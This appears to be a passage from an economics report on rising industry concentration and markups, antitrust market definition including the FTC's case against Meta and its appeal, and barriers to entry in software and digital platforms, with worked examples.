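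*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measured concentration within 676 industries from 1982 to 2012, using the Economic Census, a compulsory survey of businesses held every five years. The average share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms rose in all six sectors studied. It rose fastest in retail, by 2.3 percentage points every five years, and slowest in services, by 0.75 points. The share remained fairly low, averaging 43 percent over the period in manufacturing and 14 percent in services.

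Autor and colleagues argue that workers receive a smaller share of national income because sales have moved to "superstar" firms, which are more productive and pay out less of their revenue in wages. In support, they found that productivity grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated. Leading firms had also become more specialized. The largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982 and in fewer than nine by 2012, so a company like Amazon, which has spread into many businesses, is unusual.

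Grullon, Larkin and Michaely used company accounts in *Are US Industries Becoming More Concentrated?* (2019) and found that concentration had risen in more than 75 percent of industries since the late 1990s. In the industries where it rose most, firms had higher profit margins and made more profitable acquisitions, but the researchers found no significant gain in efficiency. The industries they studied were broadly defined, and ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) gives textile mills as a typical example.

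The two studies conflict on efficiency, which is the main innocent explanation for concentration. The census is probably the better source on efficiency, since it covers nearly all employers and divides them more finely. Shapiro and Yurukoglu also cite census research by Sharat Ganapati, who found that output and productivity grew faster where concentration rose more. The growth in output suggests efficiency rather than monopoly pricing, because a monopolist that raises its price would normally sell less.

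### Industries are not markets

Most of this research uses official industry codes, which group businesses that make similar products, whether or not customers could switch between them. One code covers all software publishers, including makers of desktop operating systems, business databases, phone apps and games. The industry could therefore look competitive even if Microsoft had every customer for desktop operating systems. A rise in the four largest publishers' share would also not show that any buyer had fewer choices.

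National concentration can also rise while local markets become more competitive. Shapiro and Yurukoglu imagine a country in which every city has one hardware store, each with a different owner, until Home Depot and Lowe's replace them all. If there are 100 cities of equal size and the two chains split sales evenly in each, the national HHI rises from 100 to 5,000. The HHI within each city falls from 10,000 to 5,000, because shoppers now have two stores to choose from instead of one.

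Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues used data from the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet to measure concentration in markets as small as a zip code. They found that concentration was rising nationally and falling locally. The local finding is shaky because Dun & Bradstreet had estimated most of the local sales figures from broader totals. Another team found that the company had estimated more than 90 percent of the figures for large firms this way.

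Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Zhang tried to measure concentration in product markets as customers see them. They used surveys by the research company MRI, which asks people about hundreds of product choices and sells the data to companies studying their competitors. One census industry, toilet preparations, covers 42 MRI markets, including deodorant, mouthwash and sunscreen. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), 42.2 percent of their markets were highly concentrated under the guidelines then in force, and concentration had been falling since 1994.

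Shapiro and Yurukoglu also report in their review that the median HHI was 2,279, so more than half of these markets would count as highly concentrated under the 2023 threshold. The median share of the top four firms fell from about 77.5 percent in 1994 to about 72.5 percent in 2019. Yurukoglu co-wrote both papers, so the review is not an independent check. Data from Euromonitor, another market-research company, show the top four firms' share of narrow American markets rising by half a percentage point between 2012 and 2019. That period is much shorter, but the rise is a reason not to treat the decline as settled.

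When Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang combined their narrow markets into broad sectors, concentration was lower but rose over time, as it does in the census data. The products were the same, so the difference must come from how markets are defined. They attribute this to efficient firms entering each other's markets. If a soap company starts selling toothpaste, toothpaste buyers gain a choice, while the company's share of the whole sector grows.

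The findings of Kwon, Autor, Rossi-Hansberg and their colleagues can therefore all be right. Large companies account for more of the economy and more of the average industry, and many shoppers still have at least as many sellers to choose from as before. Only the findings about narrow markets bear directly on market power, and they leave out much of the technology sector. The MRI surveys include operating systems but miss products businesses sell to each other, such as Oracle's databases. They also miss local services such as hospitals, where Shapiro and Yurukoglu themselves think merger policy has been too lenient.

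### Estimating markups

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) avoids the problem of defining markets by estimating each firm's markup over marginal cost. Companies do not publish their marginal costs, so the paper infers them from spending on inputs that a firm can adjust within a year, such as materials and labor.

Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million and spends $50 million on variable inputs, and that 1 percent more of those inputs gives it 0.85 percent more output. The extra inputs cost $0.5 million, and the extra output is worth $0.85 million at the current price. Price is therefore 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 times marginal cost. The general formula is

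markup = output elasticity × revenue ÷ spending on the variable input,

where the output elasticity is the 0.85 in the example. The formula holds if the firm keeps its costs as low as it can and cannot influence what it pays for inputs. It requires no information about customers or competitors, which is why researchers can apply it to thousands of firms.

They still have to decide which costs are variable. De Loecker and colleagues used "cost of goods sold," an accounting category for the direct costs of production, and treated selling, general and administrative costs as overhead. This choice makes a large difference for software. The table shows an invented software company in two years, with amounts in millions of dollars and an elasticity of 0.85 in both.

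| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Servers, support and other direct costs | 50 | 25 |
| Research, sales and administration | 30 | 55 |
| Markup if only direct costs are variable | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| Markup if all these costs are variable | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The company earns the same $20 million in both years, but its markup either doubles or stays the same, depending on which costs count as marginal. Both versions are imperfect because marginal cost should include a salesperson's commission, which the company pays on every sale, but not research, which is a fixed cost. The narrow version is probably closer to the true markup for most software, though a high markup is weak evidence of market power when fixed costs are so large.

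De Loecker and colleagues applied the method to publicly traded American companies from 1955 to 2016. The sales-weighted average markup fell to 1.21 in 1980, then rose to 1.61 by 2016. The median did not change, while the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5, so a minority of firms accounted for the increase.

Other economists have changed one step of the calculation and found smaller increases. Shapiro and Yurukoglu report that James Traina counted overhead as a variable cost, as in the last row of the table, and found that markups rose from about 1.10 to 1.16 over forty years. Chris Edmond and colleagues weighted firms by their costs instead of their sales and found a rise from about 1.10 to 1.25. Shapiro and Yurukoglu also object to assigning one markup to a company like Alphabet, which sells search advertising, cloud computing and phones, because that figure averages the markups on its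 different products in some unknown way.

The most damaging criticism concerns the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on the article, reran the original code and found that it dropped companies whose accounts did not list overhead or capital separately. The article had not mentioned this step, which removed 27 percent of the observations. With those companies restored and financial firms left out, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. Leaving out financial firms makes sense because the database counts the interest they earn as revenue but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as a cost, which gave the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 2,130 percent in 2016.

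De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few drug companies with very low sales had distorted the new results. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu then removed the entire pharmaceutical industry from the data and got almost the same results.

A better defense of the original sample may be that including carmakers pulls down the average markup because of how they keep their books. Ford has not consistently reported overhead separately, and carmakers sometimes put all their operating expenses into cost of goods sold, which makes their markups look low. But this defense would make the headline figure depend on how companies fill in their accounts, which is a poor basis for a claim about the whole economy.

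Both teams find that sales shifted toward firms with high markups, and *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a survey by De Loecker and Eeckhout, still attributes much of the rise in markups to this shift. But the original article found that existing firms' markups had risen, while the comment found that they had fallen on average. Critics of antitrust policy need evidence of a rise within firms more than evidence of the shift, because a rise within firms would suggest that companies had gained power over their customers, while the shift could just mean that people are buying more software.

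### Prices and profits

A higher markup can come from a higher price or a lower marginal cost. Conlon, Miller and colleagues point out in *Rising Markups, Rising Prices?* that the percentage change in price is roughly the change in the markup plus the change in marginal cost. An increase in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would have raised prices by a third if marginal costs had stayed the same. If prices had stayed the same, marginal costs must have fallen by a quarter. Customers are worse off only in the first case, but markup estimates alone can't distinguish between the two.

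De Loecker and colleagues calculated profit after overhead and the cost of capital, and found that it rose from about 1 percent of sales in 1980 to 8 percent in 2016. Overhead also grew, from 15 to 21 percent of total costs, but too little to absorb the higher markups. This is their best answer to the objection that they mistook fixed costs for market power, because a firm that merely recovers its research spending does not earn unusual profits. However, the profit estimates rely on the same company accounts as the markup estimates.

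In the tax records, however, Kwon and colleagues found no long-term trend in profitability over the century. It declined gradually from the 1940s to the 1980s and has risen slightly since, so a comparison that starts in 1980 starts near a low point. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2023) summarizes work by Thomas Hasenzagl and Luis Pérez, who found that rising market power did not increase profits as a share of the economy between 1970 and 2020. Profits have probably risen somewhat since 1980, but estimates of the increase depend heavily on the data and on how researchers estimate the cost of capital.

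Baker and Scott Morton argue that market power has grown, citing support from studies with very different methods and weaknesses. This is a reasonable way to handle imperfect evidence, but only if the studies' errors are unrelated. Several of the best-known studies use the same database of listed companies or the same industry codes, so a flaw in either could affect several studies at once.

### Enforcement, software and AI as causes

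Autor and colleagues doubt that weak American enforcement is the main cause of rising concentration, partly because they found similar trends in Europe, where authorities have acted more aggressively against large firms. In later European studies that Shapiro and Yurukoglu review, the top four firms' share of an industry rose by 4 to 7 percentage points and averaged about 30 percent. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Europe's trends were similar but "somewhat less pronounced than in the U.S."

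The similarity suggests a common cause, such as technology or trade, though policy may explain some of the remaining difference. The comparison can't show much more, because Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides antitrust. It is also consistent with Philippon's example of French mobile phones, since a new competitor can halve prices in one industry without visibly changing an average across hundreds.

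Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang offer more direct evidence on mergers. They divided the change in each market's HHI into the effects of mergers, divestitures, entry, exit and shifts in sales among existing firms. Mergers consistently raised concentration, by more than divestitures lowered it. Concentration still fell overall because smaller competitors gained sales from the leaders. If officials had blocked more mergers, it would probably have fallen further, at least in consumer goods. This supports part of the case for stricter enforcement, even though their main finding, that concentration fell, counts against the claim that competition has declined.

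The main alternative explanation is investment in software and other intangible assets, such as research and brands. In an earlier version of their paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found that the timing and degree of rising concentration in an industry closely matched its investment in research and information technology. This is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, since a firm that already dominates its industry has more money to invest in them.

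In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), James Bessen tried to separate cause from effect in the link between software and concentration. He studied proprietary software, which companies develop for their own use, such as a retailer's stock-tracking system. He used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences software investment but should not affect concentration in any other way. He estimated that proprietary software accounted for most of the growth in concentration, and that each industry's top four firms benefited disproportionately. If his instrument does affect concentration in some other way, which the data cannot rule out, the estimate is too high or too low.

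Maarten De Ridder's *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which software raises a firm's fixed costs and lowers its marginal costs. Firms that are especially good at using software can undercut their rivals, which discourages others from entering. Productivity jumps at first and then grows more slowly, because potential challengers have less incentive to innovate. The model can account for higher markups, fewer new firms and slower productivity growth without any change in antitrust policy, though this doesn't rule out that enforcement also had an effect.

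De Ridder's model also implies that concentration can be harmful even when its cause is technological. Firms in the model become dominant by being efficient, yet fewer firms enter and growth slows. An antitrust court would find nothing to punish unless the dominant firms also used exclusionary conduct to protect their lead.

Economists can also follow one industry over decades, using detailed data on its prices and customers. Nathan Miller reviews such work in *Rising Market Power* and concludes that technology has been the main cause of change, including in some industries where it seems to have increased market power. This method can distinguish higher prices from lower costs, which the economy-wide studies cannot. It works best in industries with stable institutions and long records, and few software markets have both.

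In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues measured companies' AI investment by counting employees with AI skills in a large collection of résumés. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, mostly by developing new products. To test whether AI caused the growth, they looked at firms whose usual recruiting universities happened to produce many AI graduates, and found similar results. The growth was mainly among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

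Their evidence is stronger for growth than for concentration, because they have many firms to compare but far fewer industries. Their data end in 2018, when a company using AI usually hired specialists to build its own prediction systems. A small firm can now rent a capable model without hiring specialists, which may weaken the advantage they found for larger firms.

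## Market shares and market power in software and digital platforms

Courts assess market power one market at a time, because economy-wide figures cannot show whether Google's advertisers or Facebook's users have alternatives. Their findings often depend on how they define the market. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge James Boasberg estimated that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had about 30 percent of the time Americans spend on social media if the market includes TikTok and YouTube. Without YouTube, Meta's share was 54 percent.

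### The hypothetical monopolist test

Courts usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. A judge starts with a narrow group of products and imagines that one firm sells all of them. If that firm would profit from a small, lasting price increase, usually 5 percent above the competitive level, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch to another product for the increase to be profitable, the judge adds that product to the group and repeats the test.

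Boasberg uses pencils as his example. Suppose a pencil sells for $1 and costs 55 cents to make, so that 100 pencils earn $45. At $1.05 each pencil earns 50 cents, and the monopolist needs to sell only 90 to earn the same amount. If fewer than 10 of the 100 buyers would leave, pencils are a market. If 15 would switch to pens, the judge adds pens and imagines a monopolist of both. In general, the share of sales that the firm can afford to lose is

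*t*/(*t* + *m*),

where *t* is the price rise and *m* is the original margin, both as fractions of the original price. A program with a margin of 95 percent can afford to lose only 5 percent of its sales. This seems to make software markets wide, but a firm often has a high margin precisely because few of its customers would leave.

### Services that charge nothing

The standard test for defining a market is whether customers would switch after a price increase of about 5 percent. It doesn't work for free products, because 5 percent of zero is zero. Charging users instead is too large a change to be a good substitute. European regulators made Meta offer ad-free versions of its apps for about €6 to €8 a month, and fewer than 0.01 percent of users bought one. That result is weak evidence of whether users would accept a slightly worse free app.

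Boasberg therefore asked whether a single owner of Facebook and Instagram would profit from making them about 5 percent worse than they would be under competition, for instance by adding advertisements. Suppose people spend 100 hours on an app and see 20 advertisements an hour. If the owner raises that to 21, it shows more advertisements in total as long as people still spend more than about 95 hours on the app.

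Quality has no standard unit of measurement. Showing 5 percent more advertisements does not make an app 5 percent worse, especially if the advertisements become more relevant or the app gains new features. Privacy could also stand in for price. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026) covers a separate lawsuit in which users say Facebook's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying for it.

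Even good data on advertisements can support opposite conclusions. Facebook withholds advertisements from a small group of users, who spend only 7 percent more time on the app. Boasberg inferred that advertisements make the app only slightly worse for users. But the same figure suggests that Facebook could add more without driving many people away. If the effect is proportional, 5 percent more advertisements would reduce people's time on the app by about 0.35 percent, and the total number they saw would rise by more than 4 percent. Advertisers would presumably pay less for each one, and that lower price, which doesn't depend on competition for users, might be what limits the number.

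Advertisers also complicate the choice of market. When users leave, the app becomes less valuable to advertisers, so a judge who looks only at users may underestimate how much the owner would lose by cutting quality. The Supreme Court's *American Express* ruling treats both sides of a platform as one market, but only when the two sides transact simultaneously. Scrolling past an advertisement hardly counts as such a transaction. In its case against Meta, the FTC proposed a market that included only the users' side.

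### Prices that are already too high

The test can also mislead if a judge starts from today's price and a monopolist has already raised it. Suppose the competitive price of a pencil is $1 and a monopolist charges $1.60, the most it can charge before buyers switch to pens. Another 5 percent increase would drive many of them away. Pens would therefore look like a close substitute, and the monopolist would appear to have many competitors, even though almost nobody would consider a pen if pencils cost $1.

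A market is defined too broadly if it includes products that buyers accept as substitutes only because a monopolist already charges high prices. Lawyers call this error the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the chemical company du Pont. The company made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. The Court nevertheless found no monopoly, because cellophane competed with waxed paper, foil and other wrapping materials, and made up less than a fifth of that wider market. Critics reply that buyers may have found the other wrappings acceptable only because du Pont charged so much for cellophane.

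The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors stronger enforcement, argues in a brief supporting the FTC that a judge should start from the price or quality that would have existed without the disputed conduct. That baseline is right in principle, but nobody can observe it.

### Shares in established markets

Courts and public bodies have still settled on figures for many digital markets. The table gives a finding for each of the main ones.

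| Market | Share | Source of the finding | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs | Microsoft, at least 95 percent | U.S. trial court, 1999 | Apple's computers, though the share would still be well above 80 percent with them included |
| General search in the United States | Google, 89 percent of queries in 2020 | U.S. trial court, 2024 | Searches on specialized sites such as Amazon, and questions put to AI assistants |
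| Ad servers, which website publishers use to manage advertising space | Google, about 90 percent | U.S. trial court, 2025 | Advertising on social networks and inside apps |
| App stores for Android phones outside China | Google, more than 90 percent of downloads | European Commission, 2018 | iPhones |
| Game transactions on mobile devices | Apple, 52 to 57 percent | U.S. trial court, 2021 | Consoles and PCs, and all apps other than games |
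| Online marketplaces in the United States | Amazon, 65 to 70 percent of sales | House Antitrust Subcommittee staff, 2020 | Retailers' own websites and physical shops |
| Rented computing infrastructure in the United Kingdom | Amazon and Microsoft, 30 to 40 percent each | Competition and Markets Authority, 2025 | Companies' own data centers, and finished software sold over the internet |

The choice of market matters much more for app stores than for Microsoft, whose share remains very high even if Apple's computers count as competition. In Epic Games' suit against Apple, the judge put Apple's and Google's stores in the same market for mobile games and did not find Apple to be a monopolist. In Epic's suit against Google, a jury accepted a market for Android apps alone and found that Google had monopolized it. An appeals court let both results stand, reasoning in the Google case that two firms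 can compete in one market but not in a narrower one.

The Amazon figure is the least well supported in the table. It comes from congressional staff, and the FTC's suit against the company was still pending when Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* appeared in late 2025. Amazon's share also looks much smaller, at roughly 40 to 50 percent, if the market is defined as all online retail. That definition makes sense for shoppers, who can buy from a retailer's own site, but outside sellers who need a marketplace have fewer alternatives.

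A market can be concentrated enough to concern officials reviewing a merger even if no firm in it has a monopoly. In cloud computing, neither leader's share would normally establish a monopoly in an American court. But two firms with 30 percent each contribute 1,800 points to the HHI, which reaches the American merger guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market even without counting their rivals.

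### The case against Meta

The FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020. It alleged that the company had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC defined this market as apps that people use to keep up with friends and family, and included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. It excluded TikTok and YouTube because, in its view, people open them for entertainment.

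Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Meta in 2021 because the agency had given almost no support for its claim that Meta had a monopoly. He allowed an amended version to proceed and held a trial of more than six weeks in the spring of 2025. By then, the share of time Americans spent viewing friends' content had fallen to 17 percent on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm. Meta had added these short videos, called Reels, in 2020 and 2021 to stop users from leaving for TikTok.

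The FTC blamed Meta for neglecting friends' posts, but internal documents pointed to another cause: people had largely stopped posting publicly and were sending private messages instead. When Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20 percent, the time they spent barely changed. Instagram users with access to Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than a control group without Reels.

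The most careful evidence on substitution came from John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phone use for four weeks, and then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Their use fell by about two-thirds. To see where the time went, List compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of the person's earlier phone use. A ratio of 1 would mean that an app gained time in proportion to how much the person already used it.

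For people paid to avoid Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. For those paid to avoid Facebook, it was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. This was a problem for the FTC, which had included Snapchat in the market but left out TikTok and YouTube, which users seemed to find closer substitutes.

Bans and outages produced similar results. When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time, and Snapchat gained less than a third as much. When TikTok was unavailable in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, use of Instagram rose by 58 or 72 percent, depending on the measure. India's 2020 ban on TikTok lasted long enough to show longer-term effects. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same trend before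 the ban. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while time in the comparison group had not changed. Their time on Instagram had risen by 150 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the comparison group.

Boasberg acknowledged that none of this evidence tested a 5 percent change in quality, but he relied on it because it all supported the same conclusion and because Meta was spending about $4 billion a year on Reels to keep up with TikTok. The FTC did not present its own measurements of substitution. Boasberg also doubted the objectivity of the FTC's main economic expert, Scott Hemphill, who had urged the agency to bring the case before it hired him.

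Boasberg was less convincing on the Cellophane fallacy. He reasoned that the fallacy could not change how users ranked the alternatives, and that outages remove a product whatever its price. But he also wrote that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopolist, which the FTC had not proved. This is circular, because a judge defines the market to find out whether the company is a monopolist.

On November 18, 2025, Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that with TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta's 30 percent share was too low as a matter of law to establish monopoly power. Without YouTube, Meta's share of time spent was 54 percent by Hemphill's own figures, down from an estimated 58 percent in 2022. Boasberg thought this was also too low, particularly since it was falling.

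### Present power and the appeal

Boasberg's ruling also depended on timing. The FTC sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. He read this to require proof that Meta had monopoly power at the time of trial. He wrote that personal social networking may once have been a separate market, perhaps as late as 2020, but no longer was.

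The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FTC Must Scale A Slick Wall To Revive Meta Suit* (2026) expected the ruling to be hard to overturn. Appeals judges defer to a trial judge's findings of fact but decide questions of law afresh, so the agency's best argument may be about timing, which is a question of law. Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026) reports the FTC's position that the court should have judged Meta's power as of the date of the lawsuit. MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that Boasberg's reading would stop courts from remedying past violations that still cause harm.

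The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) defends his reading. The Chamber points out that another section of the same Act covers a company that "has been or is using" unfair methods, so Congress knew how to cover past conduct when it wanted to. In 2021 the FTC asked Congress to add similar words to section 13(b), but Congress did not. The Chamber adds that under the FTC's theory no merger would ever be final.

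The textual argument is strong, but the result is uncomfortable because a company that bought its rivals unlawfully could escape a court order under this section if the market changed before the trial ended. This case took almost five years. The FTC could have avoided the problem by bringing the case before its own administrative judges, under the section that covers past conduct.

The FTC might still lose its case against Meta even if the court assessed market power as of December 2020. TikTok already had 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020, compared with more than 170 million at the start of 2025. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 percent. A judge using the 2020 date would find weaker competition than Boasberg did, but would still have to decide whether it was weak enough for Meta to have monopoly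 power.

The American Antitrust Institute also disputes the evidence. It argues that an outage is an infinite price increase, and that people who read books during a power cut do not prove that publishers compete with streaming services. Under cross-examination, List accepted that the $4 payment was equivalent to a 12 percent price rise. The size of the payment is a weaker objection than it sounds, because if a 12 percent rise made people cut their use by two-thirds, a 5 percent rise would probably have driven many of them away too. The Institute is more persuasive on users' reasons for switching, which Meta's experts did not ask about. Someone who replaced Instagram with TikTok may have wanted videos and still had nowhere else to see friends' photographs.

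Boasberg answered that users had left for TikTok before Meta offered Reels, when its apps showed more friends' content. Meta has since told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). These figures show what the apps mostly do today, but not whether the remaining use has a substitute. People may spend only a few minutes a day on friends' posts and still be unable to get them elsewhere.

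The Texas Office of the Attorney General (2026) filed a brief supporting the FTC on behalf of 28 states and the District of Columbia, while the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supports Meta. The FTC was still pressing the appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

### Direct evidence of market power

A plaintiff can avoid some of these arguments by showing market power directly. In the Google search case, for example, a 2020 company study found that Google would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in 2024, also found that it had raised the price of text advertisements without considering rivals' prices. In the advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema noted that Google had kept a 20 percent fee on its ad exchange for years while other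 exchanges charged less. This evidence is more persuasive than a market share alone because it shows how customers respond to a worse deal.

The FTC tried to do the same with Meta, citing a tripling of advertisements in Facebook's mobile feed between 2014 and 2022 and surveys that showed falling regard for the company. Judge Boasberg replied that the advertisements had become more relevant, the apps had gained features, and the surveys mostly tracked news coverage. He did not believe that users would prefer the versions of ten years earlier. He accepted that users might still be worse off than they would have been with more competition, but he saw no direct proof of it. Such proof is hard to find in software, where products usually improve even when one firm controls the market.

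Meta also shows more advertisements to people who are less likely to leave because of them. Boasberg considered this weak evidence of monopoly power, since cinemas and airlines also charge some customers more than others. Charging different prices shows only that a firm can price above marginal cost, as nearly every software company must.

Persistent profits are more ambiguous evidence of market power than either side admits. The American Antitrust Institute argues that TikTok cannot have constrained Meta much if Meta stayed so profitable while TikTok grew. Boasberg observed that Meta's expected returns had risen as it moved from friends' posts, where it supposedly had a monopoly, into video, where even the FTC accepted that it faced competition. Both observations are consistent with Meta competing hard for users' time and becoming much better at selling that time to advertisers. The FTC's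 experts had not tested that explanation or shown that Meta earned more than other successful technology firms.

### How long digital leaders last

Defenders of large technology firms often say digital monopolies are fragile. Myspace was the leading American social network until Facebook overtook it in about 2009. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had most of the browser market in the early 2000s and lost it to Google's Chrome within a decade or so. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and by some estimates Americans and Canadians now spend more time on it than on either Facebook or Instagram.

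Other market leaders have lasted. Google handled about 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020. Microsoft's share of PC operating systems stayed above 90 percent throughout the 1990s, and Windows still runs most desktop and laptop computers. Both sides of the debate can add more examples, so listing well-known companies proves little.

TikTok and smartphones both weakened established leaders by offering something new that bypassed the leaders' advantages. Boasberg attributes TikTok's success to smartphones, cheaper mobile data and better recommendation algorithms, which together let an app attract users without knowing who their friends were. TikTok therefore did not have to persuade whole groups of friends to switch at once. Smartphones made Windows less important even though it kept its share of PCs. Such a change could threaten any established firm, but customers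 cannot count on one arriving soon.

A successful entrant does not necessarily displace the leader. Facebook still had about 240 million monthly users in the United States in 2025, and Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. TikTok forced Meta to rebuild its products, which is a real benefit of competition. But by the FTC's account, Meta had already been a monopolist for seven years when TikTok arrived, and even if competition eventually ends a monopoly, it does not undo any harm to users and advertisers in the meantime.

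## Barriers to entry in software and digital platforms

A firm that stays highly profitable for decades must have some barrier that keeps competitors out. Jarsulic (2019), in *Antitrust Enforcement for the 21st Century*, argues that such barriers now protect much of the American economy. He calculates that companies' market value in 2015 was about twice the cost of replacing their assets, and infers that half of nonfinancial corporate profits, more than $600 billion, exceeded the competitive level. He attributes the lack of new competitors to network effects, control of data, patents and mergers. The estimate is rough because assets such as know-how are hard to value, and it can't be used to identify what protects any particular company.

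### What counts as a barrier

Economists have never agreed on how to define a barrier to entry. Joe Bain defined it in 1956 as any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In 1968, George Stigler defined it more narrowly as a cost that new firms must bear but established firms do not.

*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a small model to show that the two definitions conflict over economies of scale. The products in the model are identical and have no marginal cost, roughly like two downloadable programs that do the same job. Suppose a monopolist would earn $90 million before development costs, while two competing firms would earn $40 million each. Suppose also that developing the program costs $50 million and that this cost is sunk, so a firm can't recover it by leaving the market. The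 monopolist keeps $40 million. A second firm would lose $10 million, so it stays out, even though its entry would have cut the price by a third.

Bain would call the $50 million a barrier, but Stigler would not, because the monopolist paid it too. Stigler's definition can also exaggerate the difficulty of entry. If the leader wrote its program for $5 million and a newcomer would need $30 million, the extra $25 million is a barrier under his definition, even though the newcomer would still enter and make a $10 million profit.

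Bain's definition suits courts better because they mainly want to know whether new firms would undo a price increase, but they have not always used it. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, cite a 1984 case against AT&T in which an appeals court treated large capital requirements as a barrier, and a 1986 case in which another appeals court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in insurance. They add that a cost that only delays entry still matters, because customers are paying too much in the meantime.

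### Development costs

Large fixed costs protect a leader only if they are also sunk. If a newcomer could resell everything it had bought, it could enter whenever prices were high and leave when they fell. A software company can rent its servers and stop paying when it closes, but the code of a failed program is worth little to anyone else.

McAfee and Mialon argue that economies of scale deter entry only when customers also find it costly to switch. If switching is easy, they say, the leader may cut its output and leave room for the newcomer. In Schmalensee's model, however, customers switch freely and the leader cuts its output, but the second firm still loses money. Economies of scale alone can therefore deter entry if the market is small relative to the cost of entering. If the market in the example doubled in size, two firms would earn $80 million each and the $50 million entry cost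 would no longer deter the second.

Scale is a poor explanation for dominance in the largest digital markets. The judge in the Google search case cited a 2020 estimate by Google that reproducing its search infrastructure would cost Apple more than $20 billion. Few companies could raise that much, but Apple and Microsoft could, and Google's search business had revenue of nearly $200 billion in 2024. Building a phone app costs far less. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012. In both cases, something besides development costs must explain why more companies don't succeed.

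### Network effects

Suppose that 100 people use a messaging service whose features are worth 10 to each of them, and that every fellow user adds another 0.1. With 99 fellow users, each person gets 19.9. A new service then offers features worth 14 and the same 0.1 for every fellow user. If everyone moved, each person would get 23.9. But someone who moves alone gets only 14, so nobody moves, and the worse service survives even if its owner does nothing.

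The new service doesn't need to attract everyone at once. If *n* people have already moved, the next person gains by following them when

14 + 0.1*n* > 10 + 0.1(99 − *n*),

which is true once *n* reaches 30. An entrant that can bring over 30 people together, perhaps by paying them, can expect the other 70 to follow. The barrier is lower still if people care about a few friends rather than the whole network, because ten friends can agree to move more easily than 100 strangers. Facebook began with students at one university and added others campus by campus, so it never had to win over the whole country at once.

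Multi-homing, or using several services at once, can remove the barrier altogether. Someone who installs the new app and keeps the old one could enjoy the better features and still reach the other 99 people, for a total of 23.9 minus the inconvenience of running two apps. If that inconvenience is less than 4, even the first person to try the new app gains. Many people keep several social and messaging apps on their phones. Multi-homing helps an entrant less when using a second service takes real effort, such as maintaining another marketplace shop with its own stock and customer reviews.

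The rapid growth of Threads and ChatGPT is not good evidence that network effects are weak. Meta's Threads signed up 100 million people in five days in July 2023, but it let people sign in with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people, so Meta was extending a network it already had. By one estimate, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch, but ChatGPT, like TikTok, is useful to people whose friends don't use it. TikTok's owner had also merged it with Musical.ly, which already had a large American audience.

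App stores let a newcomer reach billions of phones cheaply, but a new social network still has to attract people when few others are using it. Google launched its social network, Google+, in 2011 and promoted it to people who already used Gmail and YouTube. In 2018 Google announced that it would close the consumer version and said that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds. People may simply have disliked Google+, but few entrants will have more money or better distribution than Google had.

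### The shortage of applications

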